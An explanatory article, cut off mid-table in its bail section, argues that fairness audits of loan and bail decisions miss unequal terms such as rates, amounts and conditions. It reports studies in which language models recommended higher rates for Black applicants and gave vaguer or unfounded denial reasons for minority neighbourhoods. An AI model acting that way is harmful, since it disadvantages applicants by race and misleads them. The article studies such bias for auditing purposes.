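# Auditing the Terms of Algorithmic Decisions, Not Only Approval or Denial

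## What a yes-or-no audit checks and what it leaves out

Banks, courts, hospitals, insurers and employers use software to help make decisions about individual people. A fairness audit independently checks whether these decisions treat some groups worse than others, for example by sex or race. Auditors usually reduce each decision to a yes or no (approved or denied, released or detained, hired or rejected) and compare how often each group gets a yes.

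Approving someone usually involves further choices. A bank that approves a loan also sets its size, interest rate and length. A judge who grants bail sets the amount and conditions, and an employer who offers a job sets the salary. These further choices are the treatment terms of the decision, or terms for short. Two groups can be approved equally often and still get very different terms, and an auditor who sees only approvals and denials cannot detect the difference.

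### Who audits, and against what

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. An auditor can work for the same company as the engineers and still be independent, as long as the two teams, or at least the two processes, are separate. The target must be specific, ideally a system in use, and the survey excluded studies of toy models that researchers had trained themselves. It covered 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, as well as work by regulators, journalists, law firms, consultancies and civil society groups. Only some of the audits led to accountability.

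Authors use different terms for these auditors. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor internal if it has any contract with the audited organisation, and external if it has none. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses "internal" for an organisation's own people, "external" for an independent party that it hires, and "third-party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits that it does not hire. In practice, the important differences are who pays the auditor and who gets the data. A hired auditor gets access, but the audited company has often chosen and paid the auditor, and according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) outside stakeholders and the public do not see internal audits as credible. An auditor without a contract has more freedom but, as Birhane and colleagues observe, struggles to get the information for a thorough investigation. This makes terms particularly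 hard to audit, because they are usually recorded in loan files and job contracts.

An auditor has to choose a standard before measuring anything, and that choice largely determines which data she asks for. The best-known standards concern selection rates. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) cites the US federal four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates between groups; New York City's Local Law 144, which requires audits of certain hiring tools and the reporting of impact ratios; and Aequitas, an audit toolkit that checks disparities against set thresholds. To compare selection rates, an auditor needs only the number of people who applied and the number selected in each group, not their salaries or interest rates.

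Recent research on audit methods often assumes a yes-or-no decision. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) defines its measures for a decision *D* that is either 0 or 1, so the gap in selection rates is the difference between two groups' probabilities of *D* = 1. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) studies auditors who gather evidence query by query until they can reach a verdict, and it covers only two groups and two possible decisions.

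*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) is finer-grained. It calculates how many points each person's score gains or loses from traits that stand in for sex or race. On Adult, a standard test set of US census records, those traits raised the favoured sex's scores by 7.49 points on average and lowered the other sex's by 7.95. But the paper checks these individual figures by testing whether their averages agree with the gap in yes rates. And the label in Adult is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, so pay, which would be more useful to compare in dollars, is reduced to a yes or a no before the audit starts.

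### Five things to keep apart

Naming the parts of a decision helps show what a yes-or-no audit leaves out. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five parts, then uses them to build a causal model of how terms affect later events.

The sensitive attribute is the characteristic an audit uses to compare groups, such as race, sex or age. Covariates are facts about the person that the decision-maker takes as given, such as income, criminal history or laboratory results. The yes-or-no label is the single value, approved or denied, that an audit reduces the decision to. The terms are everything else the decision-maker sets, and the outcome is what happens afterwards, such as repayment, re-arrest or a return to hospital.

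| Domain | Sensitive attribute | Covariates | Yes-or-no label | Terms | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lending | gender, age, race | salary, savings, employment history | loan approved | amount, duration, interest rate | loan repaid |
| Bail | gender, race, age, socioeconomic status | criminal history, type of crime | bail approved | bail amount, conditions | re-offence |
| Health care | gender, age, race, disability | medical history, laboratory results | admission to hospital | medication, surgery | return to hospital |
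| Insurance | gender, age, race | price of the goods, salary, employment history | policy approved | cost, coverage | claim approved |
| Hiring | gender, age, race | education, experience, qualifications | job offered | working hours, salary | job performance |

Some of the cells are debatable. An insurer decides whether to pay a claim, so claim approval looks more like a further decision than an outcome. A court usually learns of a re-offence through an arrest, and Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that police often arrest Black and white people who commit the same offence at different rates, particularly for minor crimes. Medication and surgery are different kinds of treatment, with no obvious scale on which one patient gets more than another.

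The most important distinction is between covariates, which describe the applicant, and terms, which the decision-maker controls. Majumdar and colleagues criticize many fairness studies for treating terms as covariates, as if an interest rate were a fact about the borrower like her savings. An auditor who does this compares "similar" applicants who pay the same rate, and so misses any gap in rates. The distinction is not always clear, because borrowers request particular amounts and job candidates negotiate, which gives them some control over the loan size or salary.

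### Ratios, odds and adjusted gaps

The adverse impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the reference group's rate. If a company hires 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.6. The four-fifths rule of thumb comes from US guidelines on hiring. Enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not regard a higher rate that way (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Smaller differences may still count where they are significant (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), so a ratio of 0.85 does not rule out adverse impact.

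The rule's official standing is in doubt. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law on discrimination at work, issued guidance on adverse impact in AI selection tools as recently as May 2023, in *Title VII and AI* (2023). But according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency plans to rescind its guidelines on selection procedures, which contain the rule, and expects to take final action in November 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The statute behind the guidelines, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, would stay in force. Researchers also use 0.80 as a convention outside hiring. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* applies it to data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant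 will reoffend, and finds a ratio by race of 0.645.

Equalised odds requires a yes-or-no predictor to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. In lending, this means that the approval rate for people who would repay must be the same in every group, and the approval rate for people who would default must also be the same in every group. Corbett-Davies and Goel class such requirements as classification parity, which covers any measure that can be computed from the two-by-two table of decisions against outcomes. They criticise all such requirements because, where the true distribution of risk differs between groups, even an accurate predictor will have different error rates, and forcing the rates to match often means deliberately misclassifying people.

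An adjusted difference is the gap between groups that remains after the auditor compares people with similar covariates. It can be much smaller than the raw gap. Calculating both gaps does not show which one should cause concern, because that is a question about fairness.

All of these measures require the auditor to know each person's group. Where nobody recorded it, auditors use imputed demographics, meaning race or sex estimated from names and addresses. These estimates are wrong for some people, which introduces errors into the comparison. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) studies a related problem, in which group labels are missing for some people. Across four prediction tasks, the missing labels mattered less than publishing a rate without the baseline needed to interpret it. Auditors should also report other figures alongside a ratio of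 approval rates.

### Sixty approvals each

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications each from Group A and Group B, and approves 60 from each group. The adverse impact ratio is 60% divided by 60%, or 1.0, which is exact parity. Approved applicants in Group A get $20,000 at 10% a year over 36 months, while those in Group B get $15,000 at 13% a year over the same term.

With equal monthly payments, a loan of *L* at a monthly rate *r* over *n* months costs *L* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) a month, and the total interest is *n* such payments minus *L*. That gives:

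| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved, out of 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Amount | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Yearly interest rate | 10% | 13% |
| Monthly payment | $645 | $505 |
| Total interest | $3,232 | $3,195 |
| Interest per $1,000 borrowed | $162 | $213 |

A Group B borrower receives $5,000 less than a Group A borrower but pays only $37 less in interest. At Group A's rate, the interest on Group B's $15,000 loan would have been about $2,424, so the higher rate alone costs each Group B borrower about $770. An auditor has to look at loan amount and interest rate together, because the smaller loan offsets the higher rate and leaves total interest nearly equal for the two groups.

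The ratio misses all this because of what the label is. Write *D* for the label and *Z* for the terms. *D* is 1 if the applicant gets any offer at all, so $20,000 at 10% and $15,000 at 13% both turn into a 1. For any particular offer *z*,

P(*Z* = *z* | group) = P(*D* = 1 | group) × P(*Z* = *z* | *D* = 1, group).

Parity in the label makes the first factor on the right the same for both groups, but it doesn't constrain the other factor, the spread of offers among the people who got one.

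A more demanding test on the same label does not help. Say that 70 of the 100 applicants in each group would repay and 30 would not, and that in both groups the lender approves 54 of the 70 and 6 of the 30. The true positive rate is 77% and the false positive rate 20% in each group, so equalised odds holds exactly, and the loans are as unequal as before. The same goes for every other measure in the classification parity family, since the two-by-two table has no row or column for terms. (The example treats repayment as fixed in advance. In reality the terms can change who repays, so the outcome column is not neutral either.)

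In the later conference version of their paper, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 2017 mortgage data that US lenders filed for New York and Texas under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The label was agreement, meaning that the bank approved the loan and the applicant accepted it, and agreement rates did not differ significantly between women and men. But their model estimated that women in New York would have received about $30,000 more at the median had they been men. Among applicants whom an equalised-odds predictor would have approved, the gap was still $28,000. In Texas, the gap was $19,000 across all loans and $21,000 among the predictor's approvals.

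Covariates such as income account for most of the gap in loan size between men and women. With these held fixed, the gap falls to about $7,000 in New York and $3,000 in Texas. For these adjusted figures, the researchers assume that no hidden factor drives both the covariates and the terms, and they treat the loan amount as the bank's choice, although the applicant had a say in it. The data therefore do not prove that banks short-changed women, but they do show that a five-figure unadjusted gap in loan size can exist even when both parity in agreement and equalised odds hold.

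### What the label loses

Most obviously, a yes-or-no audit leaves out the size of a gap. If Group B's rate rose from 13% to 30%, the ratio would still be 1.0. An auditor loses similar information by reducing a full range of scores to two categories. Local Law 144 also applies to tools that score job candidates on a continuous range, and for these the revised rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias. For example, if half of each group scores above an overall median of 50, the measure shows perfect parity even if the upper half of one group averages 90 and the upper half of the other averages 55.

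An earlier version of the rules compared mean scores, which Filippi and colleagues also reject because a mean leaves out most of the distribution. A group whose members all score 50 has the same mean as a group split evenly between scores of 10 and 90. An auditor who compared average loan sizes instead of approval rates would learn more, but would still miss a lender that gave most of Group B tiny loans and a few members very large ones.

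A group can also be approved more often and still get worse terms. Suppose the lender approves 66 applicants in Group B and, as before, 60 in Group A. The ratio for Group B is now 1.1, and a reader of the audit would conclude that the lender, if anything, favours Group B, even though its members still pay 13% for the smaller loan. This can happen innocently, if the lender approves more borderline applicants and charges them more. A lender can also raise the ratio on purpose. With 42 approvals in Group B and 60 in Group A, the ratio is 0.70, below the four-fifths threshold. Six more approvals in Group B bring it to 0.80, and the ratio would be the same even if those six were $500 loans at 30%.

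An approval can harm the borrower, but an approval ratio counts every approval as favourable. A loan whose payments he cannot keep up may leave him worse off than a refusal would have, with a default on his record. Majumdar and colleagues used German Credit, a much-used set of loan records, to study men whom an equalised-odds predictor approved and who then defaulted. They estimate that 9.1% of these men would have repaid on the terms the model would assign them if they were women. The group is probably tiny (two men out of 22 would give 9.1%), so the figure is better as an illustration of how loan terms can lead to default than as a measure of how often they do.

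Comparing terms between groups would not catch every harm of this sort, since a lender that charges everybody 30% interest has equal approvals and equal terms. Narayanan (2025) criticizes bias audits more broadly in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, calling them a ritual. Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed these audits, but as far as he knows, none has allowed an independent test of whether its product predicts job performance. His objection also applies to audits of terms, which still compare one group with another.

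Counteroffers do not fit a yes-or-no label. If an applicant asks for $20,000 and the lender offers her $12,000, somebody still has to record the result as an approval or a refusal. Suppose Groups A and B each have 60 approvals, but 20 of Group B's are counteroffers and none of Group A's are. The ratio is 1.0 if the lender records the counteroffers as approvals, but if it records them as refusals, Group B has only 40 approvals and the ratio falls to 0.67, well under four-fifths. The lender's conduct is the same in both cases. For some kinds of loan, the law determines which entry is correct.

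Audits can also miss poor offers that applicants reject. Majumdar and colleagues note that most datasets contain outcomes only where both sides agreed on the terms. This compounds selection at approval, the distortion that arises because auditors usually see terms and outcomes only for approved applicants. If applicants in Group B turn down bad offers more often than they accept them, the worst offers drop out of the records, and the remaining terms look better than those the lender actually offered. Some of the most heavily studied data lacks terms that an audit would need to examine. The COMPAS records contain no bail terms, and many lending datasets have no interest rates.

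## Lending: loan size, interest rate and length

A lender makes a series of decisions to turn an application into an offer. An auditor who compares approval rates learns the result of only one of them, the cut-off for approval.

| Step | What the lender does | What an approval audit covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk estimate | Estimates the chance of default from income, credit score, debts and similar covariates | Nothing |
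| **Cut-off** | Refuses applicants whose risk is too high | **Approved or denied** |
| Price | Sets the interest rate and fees | Nothing |
| Amount | Decides how much to lend | Nothing |
| Length | Decides how long the borrower has to repay | Nothing |
| Counteroffer | Offers terms other than those the applicant asked for | An approval or a denial, depending on how the lender enters it |

The order varies between lenders, and the steps affect each other. Risk directly affects price. According to the business school MIT Sloan, a lower credit score or a smaller down payment brings a higher interest rate on US mortgages. Black homebuyers typically have lower scores and smaller down payments, so they pay more on average even when the lender doesn't consider race. The loan's size and length also affect risk, because they help determine the monthly payment.

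A longer loan increases the total interest, but this is easy to overlook because the lower monthly payment looks like a concession. In the earlier example, a Group B borrower who took $15,000 at 13% over 36 months paid $505 a month and $3,195 in total interest. Over 60 months, she would pay $341 a month and $5,478 in total interest. A lender that gave one group the longer loan could truthfully report equal approval rates, loan amounts and interest rates while collecting 71% more interest from each borrower in that group.

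### Better predictions, more approvals, wider rate gaps

Lenders usually use machine learning to estimate risk, and it can help more members of a group get approved while raising the interest rates they pay. In *Predictably Unequal*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) worked out what would happen if US mortgage lenders replaced a traditional statistical model with a machine learning one. Slides they presented before publication (2020) give the method and the main figures.

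The researchers used 9.4 million mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013, and counted a borrower as defaulting if she fell 90 or more days behind within three years. Their traditional model was a logistic regression, or logit, which adds up a separate effect for each input. Their machine learning model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can capture interactions between inputs, such as a credit score that matters more at some incomes than at others. Neither model used the borrower's race. They fitted both models on 70% of the loans and tested them on the rest. The random forest predicted default better in that test.

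To get from predictions to offers, Fuster and colleagues assumed a simple competitive market. A lender's expected profit on a loan of *L* at interest rate *R* is

NPV = [(1 − *P*)(1 + *R*)*L* + *P* × recovery] / (1 + *ρ*) − *L*,

where *P* is the chance of default, *ρ* is the lender's cost of funds, and recovery is what the lender gets back after a default. Competition pushes the rate down until this profit is zero. Take a $100,000 loan on a $125,000 house, with funds costing 4%. The researchers set recovery at no more than 75% of the house's value, minus 10% of the loan for costs, which here comes to $83,750. A borrower with a 5% chance of default then pays about 5.1%, and one with a 10% chance pays 6.25%.

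The same equation determines the cut-off. A higher rate makes default more likely, so for some applicants no rate lets the lender break even, and the lender refuses them. The researchers therefore had to know how much the rate itself raises the risk of default. The loan records alone overstate this effect because lenders already charge riskier people more, so the researchers scaled it down using an earlier causal estimate.

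These are the results under each model. The rates are in percentage points above or below the market average at the time.

| Group | Approved, logit | Approved, random forest | Average rate, logit | Average rate, random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
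| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | +0.022 | +0.060 |

The random forest improves approval rates for every group, most of all for Black borrowers, whose adverse impact ratio against white non-Hispanic borrowers rises from 0.86 to 0.87. But the gap in average interest rates between the same two groups grows by more than 40%, from 0.105 to 0.150 percentage points. On a $200,000 mortgage, that is roughly $300 of extra interest in the first year instead of $210. An auditor who saw only the approval data would recommend the random forest on fairness grounds.

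Both effects arise because a more flexible model keeps the same average risk estimate but spreads the individual estimates further apart. In a VoxEU article about a 2018 version of the study, the researchers reported that about 65% of white non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers had lower estimated risk under the machine learning model than under the logit, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. The wider spread moves people across the approval cut-off in both directions, and in this market more gained approval than lost it. Black borrowers had the largest share refused under the old model, and those applicants cannot do worse on approval even if the new model rates them as riskier. Among borrowers who get a loan, however, every rise in estimated risk means a higher interest rate.

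The rate gap widened partly because the random forest accepted riskier borrowers. Borrowers whom only one of the two models would accept paid between 0.7 and 1 percentage point above the market average, so accepting more of them raises a group's average rate. But the gap also widened among borrowers whom both models accept. In this category, Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 0.06 percentage points more than white and Asian borrowers under the logit, and 0.09 points more under the random forest.

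Rates also varied more within each group. The standard deviation for Black borrowers rose from 0.365 to 0.461 points, so many of them must have received lower rates under the new model even though their average rate rose.

The random forest may also have worked out each borrower's race from the other inputs. It did predict race slightly better than the logit. To see how much this mattered, Fuster and colleagues gave the logit the borrower's race directly. This produced less than 8% of the improvement in fit that came from adding race and then switching to the random forest. Most of the gain came from using legitimate inputs, such as income and credit score, more flexibly. If that is right, removing stand-ins for race would leave most of the rate gap in place.

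The study simulated these rates; no lender set them. All the borrowers in the data had received real mortgages, so the study does not cover people whom lenders refused. The models also took the loan's amount and length as inputs, so the rate gaps are for loans of the same amount and length. They do not include any difference in the amount a lender would offer.

### Prices that risk cannot explain

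That simulation was built so that every rate difference reflects predicted risk. Real lenders may also charge one group more for the same risk, which is hard to prove because a lender can always point to some risk that the auditor did not measure. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by studying mortgages for which someone other than the lender bears the risk.

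Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them against default. They charge the lender a fee based on the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Once the lender has paid the fee, a default costs it nothing. If two borrowers have the same score and ratio but pay different rates, credit risk cannot explain the difference, which comes from the lender's own pricing. Loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) allow a similar comparison.

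Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more than others of equivalent risk on both kinds of loan, particularly in neighbourhoods with a high share of minority residents. They put the total cost at over $450 million a year. Fintech lenders, which take applications online and rely on algorithms instead of loan officers, had about the same disparities as other lenders on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans. Their disparities were smaller than other lenders' on FHA mortgages issued from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing from 2018 and 2019.

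People often cite the 2019 working paper by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues instead of the published version. The working paper, which is more favourable to algorithms, put the cost at $765 million a year and reported that fintech algorithms discriminated 40% less than face-to-face lenders. The published version supports an advantage for fintech only on the FHA loans, and its cost estimate is about two-fifths lower.

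*Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* (2019), a US National Bureau of Economic Research summary of a working paper, reports that Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than comparable borrowers on mortgages to buy a home, and 3.6 more on refinancing. Through fintech lenders, they paid 5.3 more on home purchases. In-person lenders also rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while fintech lenders showed no difference in rejections. On the 2019 figures, an audit of approvals alone would have found no disparity at the fintech lenders, although they charged minority borrowers about $106 more a year on a $200,000 home-purchase loan.

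The researchers have a plausible explanation for the difference between the two decisions. When a loan is guaranteed, a lender loses profit by rejecting a qualifying applicant, so they attribute the extra rejections to human bias among loan officers, which an algorithm built to make money would not reproduce. But lenders can profit from overcharging, either where they have few competitors or when borrowers seem unlikely to shop around, and an algorithm can do this as well as a person can. According to NBER, the researchers follow US legal conventions and count such pricing as discrimination when it falls disproportionately on minorities, because it is unrelated to credit risk.

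The guarantee rules out default as an explanation, but others remain. Some borrowers pay discount points, an upfront fee that buys a lower rate, so a gap in rates alone can misstate the gap in cost. Because the comparison holds the loan-to-value ratio fixed, it also cannot detect a lender that offers one group smaller loans on the same houses.

The size of the gap also depends on the period, so an audit from one year is weak evidence about another. FHFA, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, compared similarly qualified borrowers in majority Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods with those in majority white ones from 2000 to 2023. The difference peaked in 2004, at 19 basis points for purchases and 23 for refinancing, and fell sharply in 2023.

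### Smaller loans for women, marked-up rates on cars

Small-business lending offers a clear case of equal approval with unequal amounts. In *Microfinance and Gender*, Agier and Szafarz (2013) analysed 34,000 applications to a Brazilian microfinance institution, which makes small loans to entrepreneurs. They found no gender bias in loan denials, but women got smaller loans. The gap was small for modest projects and grew disproportionately with project scale, so a woman with an ambitious project might get too little to carry it out. The researchers call this a glass ceiling. The loan officer's gender made no difference.

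An average gap in loan size would understate this, because it combines a few large projects, where the institution treated women and men differently, with many small ones, where it treated them almost alike. Risk does not seem to justify the gap either. In a related paper on Brazilian microfinance, Agier and Szafarz report that women received smaller loans and also caused the lender lower losses. This is not decisive by itself, because smaller loans would lead to smaller losses anyway. They also found that a longer relationship with the lender, which should let a reliable borrower prove herself, did not solve the problem.

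Car loans differ from both cases because the approval and the price often come from different companies. Butler, Mayer and Weston describe the usual process at a US dealership in their 2021 draft, *Racial Discrimination in the Auto Loan Market*. The customer fills in a loan application, which the dealer sends to a lender. The lender decides whether to approve it and quotes the dealer a minimum interest rate, which the customer never sees. The dealer can offer the customer that rate or a higher one. The difference is called the dealer markup, and the dealer and lender share the profit from it.

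The application does not state the customer's race, and the lender's algorithm might approve and price loans identically for every group. An auditor who examined only that algorithm, including the rates it quotes, would still miss a racial gap in rates that the dealer added afterwards. To detect it, she would need the rates in the signed contracts.

Car lenders generally do not record race, so Butler and colleagues matched credit bureau records to mortgage data, which include it, for about 79,000 people a year from 2005 to 2017. Black and Hispanic applicants had an approval rate 1.5 percentage points lower than white applicants with similar finances. Those who got a loan paid rates 70 basis points higher, which cost the average borrower $410 in present value. An auditor who relied on the four-fifths rule would rarely flag this approval gap, because a gap of 1.5 points brings the ratio of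 approval rates below 0.8 only if lenders approve fewer than 7.5% of white applicants.

This study counts applicants as approved only if they ended up with a loan, so a person who turned down a bad offer counts as not approved. Some of the approval gap may therefore reflect differences in the terms applicants were offered.

If lenders had been responding to a risk that the data do not show, minority borrowers would have defaulted more often than white borrowers with similar records. They defaulted less often, and among borrowers with poor credit their default rate was 2.3 percentage points lower. The same minority borrowers were also at least as successful as white applicants when they applied for credit cards, where decisions are mostly automated. The published version of the paper (Butler, Mayer and Weston, 2023) replaces "discrimination" in the draft's title with "disparities", but keeps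 the main estimates and the conclusion that they fit racial bias better than accurate prediction of risk. The sample consists of people with mortgages, who usually have better credit than other car buyers, so the results may not apply to the poorest borrowers.

Regulation seems to have reduced discrimination in interest rates. In March 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, warned lenders that they were responsible for discriminatory rates even when a dealer set them. That December it ordered one large lender, Ally Financial, to pay more than $90 million. Butler and colleagues estimate that the extra interest minority borrowers paid fell from 84 basis points to 35 after the crackdown, mainly in areas where dealers arranged many of the loans. Lenders did not approve fewer minority applicants afterwards, which suggests that they had not needed the extra interest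 to make the loans worthwhile.

### Steering, where the approval is the harm

Steering means directing a borrower who qualifies for a cheap loan into an expensive one. It was a central complaint about US mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis, when many lenders sold both prime loans, for people with good credit, and subprime loans, which had higher rates and fees. Suppose a borrower who qualifies for a 30-year, $200,000 mortgage at 6% gets one at 8.5% instead. She pays $1,538 a month rather than $1,199, or about $4,060 more a year, but an audit of approval rates would count her as a favorable outcome for her group.

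In December 2011 the US Department of Justice announced a $335 million settlement with Countrywide Financial, formerly one of the country's largest mortgage lenders. The department alleged that between 2004 and 2008 Countrywide charged more than 200,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers higher fees and rates than white borrowers with similar credit. It also alleged that the company placed more than 10,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers in subprime loans while similar white borrowers got prime loans. According to the department, Countrywide let its loan officers and outside brokers depart from the price implied by the borrower's credit.

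Wells Fargo settled similar claims in July 2012 for at least $175 million, including $125 million for borrowers who had come to the bank through independent brokers and $50 million for down payment assistance in affected areas. The government alleged that about 4,000 borrowers were steered into subprime loans and about 30,000 were charged higher fees or rates. Neither case went to trial, so no court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

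All of these borrowers had been approved. If a lender steers more applicants from one group into subprime loans, that group's approval rate may even rise, since subprime loans have looser requirements. An auditor who looks at interest rates can also miss steering if she compares prime borrowers only with prime borrowers and subprime only with subprime, because rates could match within each category even if the lender put the wrong people in the expensive one. The type of loan is itself one of the terms, so she has to pool the two categories and compare people who had similar credit when they applied.

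### What a refusal contains

Mortgage lenders are starting to use language models. To test how these models handle applications, Bowen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 6,000 applications built from 1,000 real records, varying the applicant's stated race and credit score. The model recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Telling it to avoid bias closed the approval gap but only narrowed the gap in rates, so an auditor who checked only approvals would have missed the remaining disparity.

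Refusals can also differ in the reasons given. A refused applicant gets no loan terms, but in the United States she does get reasons, which she can use to decide what to change before she applies again. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, audited the decisions and reasons of four small language models. They started from real 2023 applications that lenders had denied, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They gave each model every application twice, once unchanged and once changing only the neighbourhood's income and minority percentage to those of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. This made 8,373 pairs. The model had to approve or deny each application, and to explain a denial by choosing from the nine standard reasons that US lenders report.

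Three of the models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often in most comparisons, which an ordinary approval audit would catch. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, in Llama-3.1-8B for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had almost no gap in denials, but the reasons it gave differed considerably. When it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the original and 2.56 for the white-neighbourhood version. It cited "Other" in 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the white-neighbourhood versions.

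"Other" is the least useful reason on the list because it gives the applicant nothing to fix or dispute. Some of the more specific reasons were unfounded. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of Llama adapted for finance, gave credit history as a reason more often in minority neighbourhoods, although the applications contained no credit history. Three models cited collateral more often for the minority version of an application, even though the loan-to-value ratio was the same in both versions. An applicant who believed such a reason might spend months fixing the wrong problem.

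Agarwal and colleagues compared each model's reasons with those the real lender had given for the same application and found little overlap, so the models were not just copying lenders. Agarwal and colleagues also cite an analysis of lenders' records from 2018 to 2021, which found that lenders gave "Other" as a reason more often for applicants of colour than for comparable white applicants, but cited insufficient collateral less often.

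It is uncertain how far these results apply to actual lending. The models have only seven to eight billion parameters, and lenders are more likely to use larger commercial models. The applications did not include credit scores or savings, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood figures. No human reviewed the output.

Instructions against bias were less effective here than in the GPT-4 Turbo study. An instruction to decide fairly and comply with the law widened the denial gap in the Qwen2.5-7B model from 4.1 to 6.8 percentage points. Across the four models, minority neighbourhoods received "Other" significantly more often in 20 of 60 comparisons without the instruction and in 35 with it. Agarwal and colleagues caution that they sent the instructions in a different format from the one each model had learned, which may have changed how closely the models followed them.

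## Criminal justice: bail amounts, release conditions and sentence length

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can go home until trial, and on what terms. She can accept a promise to return, require a cash deposit, or add conditions such as regular reporting, a curfew, drug tests or a GPS monitor. As in lending, software often estimates the risk, in this case that the person will miss court or commit a new crime.

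### From a score to a bail order

Dane County, Wisconsin, used a risk-scoring tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions have adopted. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes how it worked in Dane County. Staff entered the person's age, current charge and criminal history, but not race or sex. The PSA produced two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, along with a warning flag for violent crime.

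A second formula, which each jurisdiction can design for itself, turned these scores into recommended terms. Dane County's formula had four bail levels: no cash, up to $500, $501 to $2,500, and more than $2,500. It also recommended a level of supervision, which determined how often the person had to phone or visit the county's pretrial office.

The commissioner, the judicial officer at the hearing, then set bail and could ignore the recommendation. Hearings typically lasted three to seven minutes. Commissioners also decided whom to refer to the pretrial office for supervision but rarely specified a level. If the formula had recommended one, the office applied it automatically. The formula's recommendation was therefore only advisory for bail, but in practice it determined how often many people had to report. An auditor who studied only the commissioners' orders would miss this effect on supervision.

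Small differences in risk score can change these terms. MDRC, a US research organisation, studied two western jurisdictions where score cut-offs separated the levels of supervision, the lowest being no supervision. If many members of one group score just above a cut-off, they have to report more often than people who score just below it.

### Two meanings of "released"

In Wisconsin, a person with a signature bond signs a promise to return to court and pays nothing up front. A person with cash bail must deposit the full amount before leaving jail, and the state has no commercial bail bond companies to post it for a fee. Someone who cannot raise the money stays in jail, just as if the court had refused release. An auditor could still reasonably record both orders as "released", since the court has agreed to let both people go.

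Courts sometimes set high bail with the intention of keeping a person in jail. According to Greiner and colleagues, Wisconsin's procedure for holding someone without bail was so burdensome that officials considered it unusable. A commissioner who did not want near-automatic release set cash bail instead, knowing that a high amount might keep the person in jail until the case ended. If an auditor counted every bail order as a release, almost everyone in the county would count as released, and the adverse impact ratio would be about 1.0 whatever the bail amounts.

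An auditor could count who actually left jail, but this mixes the court's decision with the defendant's finances. Suppose a judge sets bail at $1,000 for everybody, and 80 of 100 defendants in Group A can pay but only 50 of 100 in Group B. Group B's release rate is then 0.63 times Group A's, although the terms are identical. The auditor needs to know both the bail amount and whether the defendant paid it. She also needs to know about other reasons for detention, because some people with signature bonds stay in jail at the request of immigration or other authorities.

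MDRC's *Pursuing Pretrial Justice Through an Alternative to Bail* describes New York City's Supervised Release programme, which since 2016 has let judges require regular meetings with programme staff instead of setting bail. This helps people who cannot pay, but recording them only as "released" also leaves out the meetings they must attend.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County tested the PSA in a randomised trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Commissioners saw the scores and recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed the first year's data, using only each person's first hearing, which left 1,891 cases. They sorted the decisions into three grades instead of two: signature bond, small cash bail and large cash bail, with the division at $1,000. Their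 counts give these percentages:

| Group | PSA shown | Cases | Signature bond | Small cash bail | Large cash bail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-white women | No | 81 | 79.0% | 13.6% | 7.4% |
| Non-white women | Yes | 73 | 91.8% | 8.2% | 0.0% |
| White women | No | 115 | 79.1% | 14.8% | 6.1% |
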